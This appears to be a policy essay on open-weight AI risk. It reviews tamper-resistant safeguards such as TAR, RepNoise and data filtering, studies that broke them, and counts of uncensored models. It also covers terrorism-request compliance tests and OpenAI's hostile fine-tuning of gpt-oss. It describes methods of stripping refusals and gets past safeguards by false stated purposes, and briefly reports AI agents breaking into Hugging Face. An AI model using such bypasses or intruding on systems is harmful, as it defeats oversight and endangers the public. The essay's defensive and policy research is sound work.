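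Restricting models is the only option in the bottom row, where an average person or a hobbyist could make the weapon even though the law already controls the materials heavily. Wherever else that option appears, officials could choose another measure instead. Controlling fine-tuning is a sensible answer to what Zhan and colleagues had shown, but it is possible only for hosted models, not for weights that people run on their own machines.

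The table also suggests a way around the problem of the rising baseline, because its columns describe what a person can do, not how much the latest model adds. Four small improvements that together brought a weapon within reach of hobbyists would trigger the same response as one large improvement. But the agency's general rule for intervening still compared marginal risks with marginal benefits, and it asked the experts in the example to consider the "additional assistance" that a model provides.

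To classify a model correctly, NTIA suggested that evaluators begin by testing the leading open and closed models as an attacker would. It did not tell them to remove the models' refusals first, although its own account of refusal removal implies that they should. A model that still declines requests would look safer than the version hostile users would run. Even after that testing, officials would need an uplift study to learn whether a hobbyist could get a working result by following the instructions of a model without refusals.

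## Attempts to build safeguards that survive modification

The safety-removal studies could not settle NTIA's question about the prospects for better safeguards on released weights. Developers had trained the models in those studies to refuse users' requests, not to withstand changes to their weights, so the fragility might have come from the methods of 2023 rather than from open release itself. Since then, most attempts to protect a finished model have failed when outsiders tested them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has held up better, at least for some subjects.

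*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review by Stephen Casper of MIT and 21 co-authors, accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards built into any model's weights. A group with enough money could also train its own model. The practical question is how much harder a safeguard makes misuse, and whether the added difficulty would stop people who could otherwise do serious harm.

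### Making harmful modification expensive

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which NTIA later cited, set out this aim before any of the six removal studies appeared. The Stanford team assumed that model weights would eventually be released or leaked, and wanted a last line of defence inside the model. Pretraining gives everyone who adapts a model a head start, including people with harmful aims. The team tried to remove that head start for harmful tasks while keeping it for useful ones, so that an attacker would do just as well starting from random weights.

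They defined the head start as a difference between two scores:

*head start = best score after fine-tuning the released model on n examples − best score after training a blank model on the same n examples*

A perfect safeguard brings this figure to zero or below for the harmful task. If the attacker has plenty of examples, even a blank model may learn the task, and the head start is then the computing saved by starting from the released model. The team tested only the case where examples are scarce.

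One training method simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task. It then measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. It also rewards good performance on the useful task, because otherwise the easiest solution would be to ruin the model.

The team tested this on a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The useful task was to identify each person's profession. The harmful task was to identify their gender, which stood in for a government using software to identify members of a minority. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings but did hardly better with the treated model than with an untrained one, and the treated model could still identify professions. An older method, which removes information about gender without rehearsing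 the attack, made no difference once the attacker had fine-tuned the model.

The biography experiment also showed that the method doesn't protect against tasks a model can easily learn from scratch, because it only removes the advantage of pretraining. With the original pronouns in the text, an untrained model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so the team replaced all the pronouns with "they". The developer also has to decide in advance which uses to block and collect examples of them. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence and left open whether people could still fine-tune such a model for new, harmless purposes, which is much of the reason for releasing weights.

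### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive deliberate modification of the model's weights. Researchers measure it by how much hostile further training the safeguard withstands, usually counted in steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights are adjusted once. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still does well on a measure of safety after a broad range of strong attacks. The paper assumes an attacker who can change the weights freely but has a limited budget, such as 500 steps, and will not spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost.

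How researchers measure safety depends on the safeguard's purpose. If the safeguard consists of refusals, they count how many harmful requests the attacked model answers. If it is meant to keep the model ignorant of a subject, they test the model's knowledge, usually with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A good safeguard lowers the score to about that level and keeps it there throughout the attack. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but not itself dangerous, so a high score does not show that a model could help anyone make a weapon.

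A study has to report the model's general ability as well as its safety score. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could otherwise get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. Budgets are hard to compare between studies because some researchers count steps, which vary in their number of examples, while others count examples, words or hours of computing. According to the Casper review, nobody has yet established a standard procedure.

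### Rehearsing the attack on a larger model

Tamirisa and colleagues, a team from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, applied Henderson's idea to a model that people actually use, the chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal response to text on the dangerous subject. Training then reinforces it by looking for the weights θ that minimise this sum:

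*λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)*

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack of 64 steps, and the average covers several kinds of attack. L₁ is low when the attacked model still does badly on the dangerous subject, and L₂ is low when the model keeps its general ability before any attack. The two λ values set how much each term counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues changed Henderson's method mainly in L₁. When they trained a model to maximise the attacker's errors, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions evenly across many possible next words. In training, this hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

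They then fine-tuned the model in up to 26 different ways, most of them for 500 steps. The WMDP columns show the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in each subject, and the last column shows its MMLU score with the related subjects left out.

| Subject | WMDP, ordinary Llama 3 | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | WMDP, best of four other methods after attack | General knowledge, ordinary model and TAR |
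|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

The other methods failed under attack, while TAR mostly held up. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, whereas the hostile fine-tuning of 2023 had barely changed the performance of the models it altered. A developer competing for users would be reluctant to accept such a drop.

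TAR did much less to protect refusals, the safeguard that the 2023 studies had removed. After an attack, the protected model complied with about 64% of the jailbreak attempts in a test set, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. The protection also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

### What broader testing found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put two such defences, TAR and RepNoise, through a wider set of tests. The team came from Princeton and Google and included Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Peter Henderson. RepNoise, a method by Rosati and colleagues, pushes a model's internal representation of harmful questions towards random noise. Rosati's team had reported that a Llama 2 model protected this way still refused over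 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. An early version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

Neither claim held when the tests were changed slightly. The original RepNoise tests had shown the model its training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. The Princeton and Google team shuffled the order and repeated the attacks on both defences five times each. On TAR they used three 1,000-step attacks from the original paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. Over five runs, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the score of the unprotected model. One success is enough for an attacker, who can keep trying. RepNoise failed in a similar way in two of the three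 settings tested.

The attacks became more reliable when the team replaced the defenders' own code with a standard software library or slightly changed the training settings. The team also raised the first released TAR model's score on the biosecurity questions from about 25% to over 45% without any training, by putting the questions in the model's normal chat format and reading its complete answers. A revised version corrected this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

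The protected models had apparently not lost the knowledge in question. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored most of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on material it was meant to retain restored most of its score on the material it was meant to lose. Qi and colleagues argue that training on unrelated text could not bring back information a model had really lost. They suspect that TAR works largely by making the first few steps of further training unstable, a weakness that Tamirisa's team had tried to remove. They found that an attacker could get past this instability.

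They also objected to how the TAR paper reported its results. Of the 28 attacks in its early version, 20 used the same approach on the same data with different settings, and the main figure was the average over all 28. Averages are a poor guide to security because an attacker will use whichever method works best. One common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning largely broke TAR in the original tests, but the paper did not stress this when describing TAR's security.

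The criticism applies to two defences, and the team grants that both may make attacks harder in some cases. They compare a safeguard to a safe rated TL-15, which can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and they recommend that developers describe safeguards in the same way. They also see value in more modest aims, such as keeping a model's safeguards intact when a company fine-tunes it on harmless data. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites their study, claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands.

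Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, confirm that TAR seriously damages a model. They fine-tuned eleven models on hostile data for 500 steps and, every 100 steps, multiplied each model's safety score by its general ability score. A model's overall score is the area under the curve of these products. TAR came last, averaging 0.917 for safety over the whole attack but only 0.144 for general ability, which is worse than guessing on a test with four options. Of the other two defended models, one scored slightly above an undefended Llama model and one slightly below. With only 100 questions per test, such small differences mean little.

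This scoring method counts a model's collapse under attack as a failure, although a model that becomes useless when someone tries to misuse it is roughly what Henderson had in mind. The four attacks in *TamperTest* cannot show whether the model also collapses when someone adapts it for a legitimate purpose, which is the important question.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Safeguards added at the end of training have to suppress knowledge the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep models from learning such knowledge in the first place. They built several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, training each on 550 billion tokens, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 2. The team trained one model on the full data and others on versions with text on biological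 threats removed.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a list drawn up from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. Most documents contained hardly any of these terms and were kept. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they skipped the language model and dropped every document that the word list caught, about one in twelve.

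They also found that WMDP was easy to game, since a program that always chose the longest answer would score 46%. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which took around 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of existing defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the best rival method, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. The team found no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge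 outside biology, so tamper resistance does not have to bring the losses seen with TAR.

The team also had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with false information, then added them to the training data to try to mislead attackers. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The team suspects that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

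The authors set out several limits themselves:

- The models are small and much weaker than the best open-weight models of similar size, and nobody had trained them to follow instructions or hold a conversation.
- The tests measure factual knowledge through multiple-choice questions about a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject.
- Other attacks might work better than the ones they tried.
- A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the test included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking stopped this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

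The last problem may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. But the Casper review notes that human experts search better than novices, and that nobody has directly tested whether a large model trained on a subject also uses search results better than one that wasn't.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is a modest budget in absolute terms. Someone who can manage 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The 300 million tokens are also less than a thousandth of the text used in pretraining, so the experiment falls far short of Henderson's standard of making an attacker start from nothing. The team did not test beyond 10,000 steps, so the true limit could be higher.

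O'Brien and colleagues expect that attackers would find it harder to get the text than the computing power. Making the WMDP questions and data cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. If so, an attacker would have to find the filtered knowledge before restoring it to a model, whereas removing refusals requires only examples of a model agreeing to requests. It is unknown how much this would hold back a competent group, and the Casper review, which O'Brien helped to write, says it is unclear whether getting the data would be a meaningful bottleneck.

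### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering pretraining data has not protected a model's behavior in the same way. Two other groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the data, and the resulting models sometimes resisted hostile prompts less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered models.

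The researchers hypothesize that models acquire knowledge and tendencies from different sources. Precise scientific facts appear in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Insulting someone or agreeing to a request takes no special information, and a model can pick up these habits from ordinary text or a small amount of fine-tuning. A model may even need some exposure to abuse in order to recognise and reject it. This hypothesis fits the results of the 2023 removal studies.

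The Casper review reaches a similar view after surveying more of the literature. It reports that filtering can make a model durably ignorant of an entire field of science or engineering, but does not work for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. The review also cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which one form of filtering proved ineffective. Details of the method may explain why the results differ, but developers publish too little about their filters to confirm this. For defences added after pretraining, the review found that outside testers could generally break even the best within several hundred steps, although the inventors often claimed resistance to thousands of examples.

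The review's assessment of filtering is not wholly independent, since Casper and O'Brien led the *Deep Ignorance* project and four of their co-authors on the review are from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*, ranks filtering and audits in which testers have full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. It says that a few dozen training examples can defeat current fine-tuning defences in minutes. It also cites separate work by Anthropic, which found that filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones.

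Work published in 2026 has worsened the outlook for defences added after pretraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a test. Someone who runs a model on their own computer may be able to bypass its safeguards more easily by manipulating its prompts or internal activity than by training it further. A developer that reports only how many training steps a safeguard withstands may therefore be defending against the harder method.

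### What each side would gain

If filtering training data worked as well on the largest open-weight models as it did on small ones, supporters of the fragility argument could no longer treat fragility as a property of every safeguard in released weights. An attacker cannot undo the filtering in a finished model and can only try to supply what was left out. The argument would still apply to fraud, harassment, propaganda and other misuse that takes little specialist knowledge. No tested method reliably stops a determined person from getting a model to help with these, and thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards disabled are already online.

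People who favour restrictions could make a narrower and more practical demand. Instead of asking governments to ban the release, they could ask developers to leave particular subjects out of the training data and to attack the finished model before releasing it. This demand might also have legal weight. Tamirisa and colleagues note that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If filtering adds less than 1% to the cost of a training run, a developer has less excuse for skipping it.

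Supporters of open release would be able to show that a new model adds little risk. If the model contains no more information about biological weapons than an ordinary reader knows, any help it gives comes from material the user has already found. That would satisfy a marginal-risk test on the subject where the possible harm is greatest. It would also answer the claim that the best models are safe only if they stay hosted.

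Filtering one model achieves little if an equally capable unfiltered model is freely available. Henderson and colleagues made the same point about restricting access to a model. Filtering cannot remove dangerous knowledge from models that people have already downloaded, but it could stop the baseline from rising with each new release if all the leading developers of open-weight models adopt it.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data also hinders honest users. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is useful for making vaccines, and a laboratory trying to restore it to a filtered model would face the same obstacle as a terrorist. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the operator of a hosted model could give trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict access to trusted users, so in this respect filtering gives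 hosted models a further advantage.

Research on filtering training data gives neither side of the policy debate much support on hacking, because attackers and defenders need to know about the same software flaws. The Casper review lists this overlap as an open problem for filtering. A model trained without material on these flaws would be of little use to the people who repair them.

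## Capable open models in 2025 and 2026: tests and observed misuse

Most of the safety-removal studies of 2023 and 2024 used models clearly weaker than the best hosted models of the time. Supporters of open release could argue that an altered Llama 2 gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. That argument needs new evidence now that the open-weight models of 2026 trail the best hosted ones by only a few months. Some of the most careful measurements concern hacking, for which filtering the training data is a poor remedy.

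### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model of any kind was not clearly better.

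The "not clearly better" standard favours the open-weight models, because a model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of many re-estimates made from resampled test results. When the researchers required its actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

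Four months is therefore probably a low estimate. Epoch AI gives two further reasons: open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests, and companies with closed models do not always release their best models. Even the higher estimates are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had put the gap at less than a year.

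The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. In July 2026 it reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice work to problems for people with ten years' experience, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models of four months earlier. The institute also built simulated computer networks to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. On one 32-step attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

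The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, so these results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company. The testers also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and probably underestimated them slightly. But in April 2026, two hosted models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

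The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the AI Safety Institute, reached similar figures for GLM-5.2. Later measurements appear on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

| Measured by | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, many tests combined | Best available each day, January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
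| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reading furniture-assembly photographs | Open-weight models generally | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

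Epoch AI's October figure is longer than most of AISI's, which might mean that open-weight developers are taking longer to match the jumps of April, but the tests differ too much to be sure. According to The Decoder, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, outperformed GLM-5.2 on hacking in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

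Safety removal hardly mattered in the hacking tests, because the open-weight models seldom refused. DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined a few of AISI's tasks but complied when the testers asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks on software, and Kimi K3 gave similar help without refusing. GLM-5.2 did block some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models CAISI used for comparison.

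### A timeline for a short gap

A short gap between a hosted model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it can make the open-weight release look either less or more dangerous. Suppose a hosted model gains a new hacking ability on 1 January, and researchers begin an eight-month uplift study of it that day. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, somebody removes its refusals within days.

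| Event | Open models 4 months behind | Open models 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model gains the ability | 1 January | 1 January |
| Open-weight model matches it | 1 May | 1 January of the next year |
| Uplift study reports | 1 September, four months after the open release | 1 September, four months before the open release |
| Time for defenders to prepare | 4 months | 12 months |

If the gap is four months, a supporter of open release can point out that customers have been able to buy the ability through the hosted model since January. The open-weight model adds only the help that the hosted model's operator successfully blocked. If another developer is due to publish an equally good model on 1 June, stopping the first release delays attackers by only one month.

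An opponent can argue from the same dates. If the operator's filters work well, most attackers cannot use the ability until 1 May, and by then defenders have had only four months to find and repair the flaws it exposes. AISI likewise describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

If open-weight models trail hosted ones by twelve months, an attacker who can jailbreak a hosted model has little reason to use a weaker open-weight one. A shorter gap makes an altered open-weight model more valuable to an attacker, but it also makes withholding any single model less useful. Which effect is larger depends on how well hosted safeguards work and how many open-weight developers are close to the frontier.

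It also depends on who can use the best hosted models. If a company offers its strongest model only to selected customers, the public baseline is the weaker model that everyone can buy. An open-weight model could then be the first widely available model with the ability in question.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI modified the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as a hostile user might. Other developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* criticises this practice because determined attackers will modify the model.

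OpenAI's researchers assumed a much richer attacker than the one in the 2023 studies, where Gade and colleagues had spent under $200. This attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers also used OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Few outsiders could match those methods in 2025.

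The team first removed the model's refusals, after which the model declined almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. A leading developer had now reproduced the 2023 finding on its own model. The team then trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

For biology, it used four main tests and compared the altered model with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. It used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model.

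| Test | What it asks for | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
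| TroubleshootingBench | Reasons why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model fell short of the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to better use of a web browser. An attacker with a far smaller budget may therefore have been able to achieve much of the same gain as this seven-figure attack.

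SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had taken part in the 2023 exercise with Llama 2, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and the tested version of Qwen3 came out, so DeepSeek R1 was the only other open-weight model in this comparison.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error, and failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably could not. OpenAI compared the hacking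 results only with o3, so they don't directly measure added risk over other open-weight models.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could already do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. OpenAI did not alter rival open-weight models as it had altered gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. If anything, the comparison overestimated what gpt-oss added, which strengthens the conclusion.

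The researchers list other limits, including little specialist data, simple software around the model, and tests that mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also warn that a series of releases can raise the baseline.

### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked several outside groups to comment on its methods, including METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and rated six of them highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, and METR counted eight.

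METR's main objection concerned OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, which OpenAI said gpt-oss had not reached. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines "High" as giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss was on average no better than o3. But OpenAI had not published the scores that would qualify a model as "High". When METR pressed, the company replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

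The missing thresholds matter because o3 was close to them. According to METR, it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' scores, and OpenAI corrected them after METR asked for further checks. Outsiders can use the study to compare gpt-oss with other models, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 was safe.

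METR's role was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were about catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise, or what might happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker retrained the model. METR gives the example of a biology company that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to a confidential draft, but says its conclusions did not change.

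METR's objections are mainly about whether other people can check OpenAI's decision. They do not suggest that OpenAI got the comparison wrong, and its test was much more demanding than the refusal counts in earlier releases.

The result is also dated. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and o3 about 147. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight successor to Kimi K2, scored about 152, although its margin of error overlaps with o3's. The index measures general capability and is weak evidence about biology in particular, but the argument that an open-weight model falls short of o3 may no longer hold for the strongest ones. OpenAI's researchers had expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. Stephen Casper of MIT, who led the 2026 review of open-weight risk, said in November 2025 that few developers had adopted tests in which the evaluators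 alter the weights.

### Counting altered models

In the same talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) invited his audience to search the hosting site Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated". An abliterated model is one whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. The searches returned about 7,000 models.

Later counts use other methods. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the site carried tags of this kind (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In late September, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards (CBS News, *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). A repository holds the files for one upload, and people often upload a single model in several sizes, so repositories should outnumber distinct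 models. Most of the apparent fourfold rise since 2025 could come from the change of method.

Any of these counts shows that an attacker need not remove a model's refusals personally, but the counts are a weak guide to harm. A label in a file name does not prove that the refusals are gone, or that the altered model still works well. Download counts would be more informative, but they would not separate criminals from novelists, researchers and people who dislike being lectured. After *Transformer*, which published Stokel-Walker's article, looked into the matter, many such models remained on Hugging Face, although the site had removed one marketed for cyberattacks.

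In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, used purpose-built tools to strip the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 within minutes, according to *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026). The altered models then answered prompts about creating a biological weapon and building malware to steal card details, and wrote stories about child sexual abuse.

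The test extends Volkov's 2024 result to later models and shows that journalists could reproduce it with an outside group's help. But both models were over a year old by then and much weaker than the best open-weight models of 2026. The answers about weapons show only that the models will respond to such requests, while the abusive stories are harmful in themselves.

### Tests with terrorist requests

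Tech Against Terrorism tested model compliance on a larger scale in a pilot published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the models, which outside developers had stripped of their safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The organisation also tried to measure whether the answers were useful. It had software search the web for the same information and graded what each model added. About a third of all the answers gave real assistance beyond the search results. Because it includes a search baseline, this measure is closer to the marginal-risk question than a refusal rate is. But graders judged the text and nobody tried to use the answers, so this was not an uplift study. It also did not compare how much useful help stripped and hosted models gave.

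One result of the pilot weakens the case that removing safety training matters most. When the researchers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A terrorist willing to lie can therefore get considerable help from models whose safety training is intact, including hosted ones. With an altered model, the terrorist doesn't need to lie and leaves no record with a company.

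A follow-up in October tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests. Three in five failed, but the standard was strict. A model failed if it gave even one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall. Open-weight and closed models scored similarly while their safeguards were in place. Every model whose safeguards had been removed failed. The smaller Llama 3.1 scored 97 before its safeguards were removed and about 3 afterwards.

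CBS News quotes the organisation's founder, Adam Hadley, as saying that loss of control over AI has "already happened" because people have broken so many open models. According to his organisation's more guarded report, the test measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether a person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models.

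That absence is weak evidence that the danger is small, because nobody monitors a model on a private computer and cases usually come to light only after an arrest or an attack. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 plots and attacks in which somebody used AI as an assistant, but the list covers AI tools in general, so it cannot show that altered open-weight models made the difference.

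### Harm and demonstrated attacks

The best-documented harm still comes from sexual images. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, as observing that offenders prefer open models for generating such images because the models run offline and without moderation. This evidence describes actual offenders and agrees with what NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues had found by 2024. Like the earlier evidence, it concerns image generators, not language models.

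The evidence on hacking has moved from puzzles to real software. When programmers fix a flaw in an open-source program such as the Firefox web browser, the fix can become public before users receive the update, and anyone who studies it may be able to work out the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from a victim.

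This is much stronger evidence of dangerous ability than a written answer because the attacks worked, though they were a demonstration by researchers and had no victims. A hosted model of equal skill could presumably do the same unless its operator intervened. A criminal group would also care less about the price than about the days it would save between the release of a fix and its installation.

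Defenders use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The incident complicates the view that openness is the main source of danger, because the attack came from a closed developer's systems.

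Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company hosts open models, so he has a stake in the debate. A critic quoted in the same article calls the claim overstated and says developers should not openly release dangerous capabilities, because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

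## United States policy after the NTIA report

In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted, monitor the risks and keep the option of acting later. The government has since followed the advice against restrictions much more closely than the advice to monitor risks. Legislators and officials still mentioned that people can remove the safeguards from released models, but they seldom named the experiments that supported this claim. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, they argued less about whether weights should be open and more about whose open weights Americans should use.

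### Responsibility for altered copies in SB 1047

California's legislature came closest to writing the removal finding into law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to assess and guard against catastrophic misuse. The state senate passed it 32 to 1. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the non-profit that had supplied computing for Palisade's 2023 experiments.

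In its June 2024 form, California's SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. No existing model came near that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). The harms the bill covered were also very large, such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage.

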